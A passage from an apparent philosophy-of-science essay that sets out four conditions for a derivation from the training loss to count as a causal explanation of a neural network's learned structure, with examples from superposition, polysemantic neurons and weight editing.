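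Training has to reach the option that is best according to the derivation, or at least favor it over the alternative in question. The fourth-power networks meet the weaker requirement, because training led them to share neurons rather than ignore half the features. A stricter test would start a network at the alternative, nudge it slightly and see whether training moves it away. The requirement that training favor the best option excludes neurons that come to serve two features by accident, because in those cases sharing has the same loss as not sharing.

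The structure also has to change as predicted when researchers change the data, the width or the loss. This is the main difference between an explanation and a mere prediction, and Woodward's account of explanation requires this kind of dependence. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Researchers can change how a network stores its features by making the features rarer, and can make it share neurons by changing an exponent. The grid-cell models failed this test because the grids depended on the outputs the programmers chose, not on the task. The explanation of GPT-4's errors has not been tested this way, because nobody varied the objective while keeping the rest of the model the same.

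The structure should recur across seeds in the respects that the derivation covers. The fourth-power networks all spread their errors evenly, though the loss does not determine which codewords they use. If only some seeds produce a structure, the loss may explain why it is possible, but we need the seed to explain why a particular network has it. We also need to change the supposed cause, because comparing seeds can miss its effect. The 25 language models showed no link between the specialised heads and grammar, perhaps because the heads varied too little between models, and the link became clear only when Saphra and her co-workers intervened.

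Finally, researchers have to rule out other causes that would produce the same result. Braun and colleagues' network had the low loss expected from shared computation, but leaks between features were the actual cause. The best experiments are those for which the rival explanations predict different results. Widening a layer would be such a test for the two explanations of polysemantic neurons.

A derivation that meets all four conditions is a causal explanation of why a network has one structure rather than another that training could have reached. As Novick argued about selection, it does not explain why other structures were never available; that depends on the architecture and the learning rule.

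A derivation from the loss also may not let us predict what happens if someone edits a particular weight. The tiny network has two mirror-image solutions, one with weights of 1 and −1 and the other with −1 and 1, and we cannot distinguish them by a derivation from the loss. When only the second feature is active, the network outputs that feature's value multiplied by the square of the second weight. If we add 0.1 to the second weight in each solution, the first network outputs 81% of the correct value and the second outputs 121%. We have to look at the weights to predict which effect we will get. If training then resumes, the loss becomes informative again, because training pushes both networks back towards the arrangements they had before the edit.
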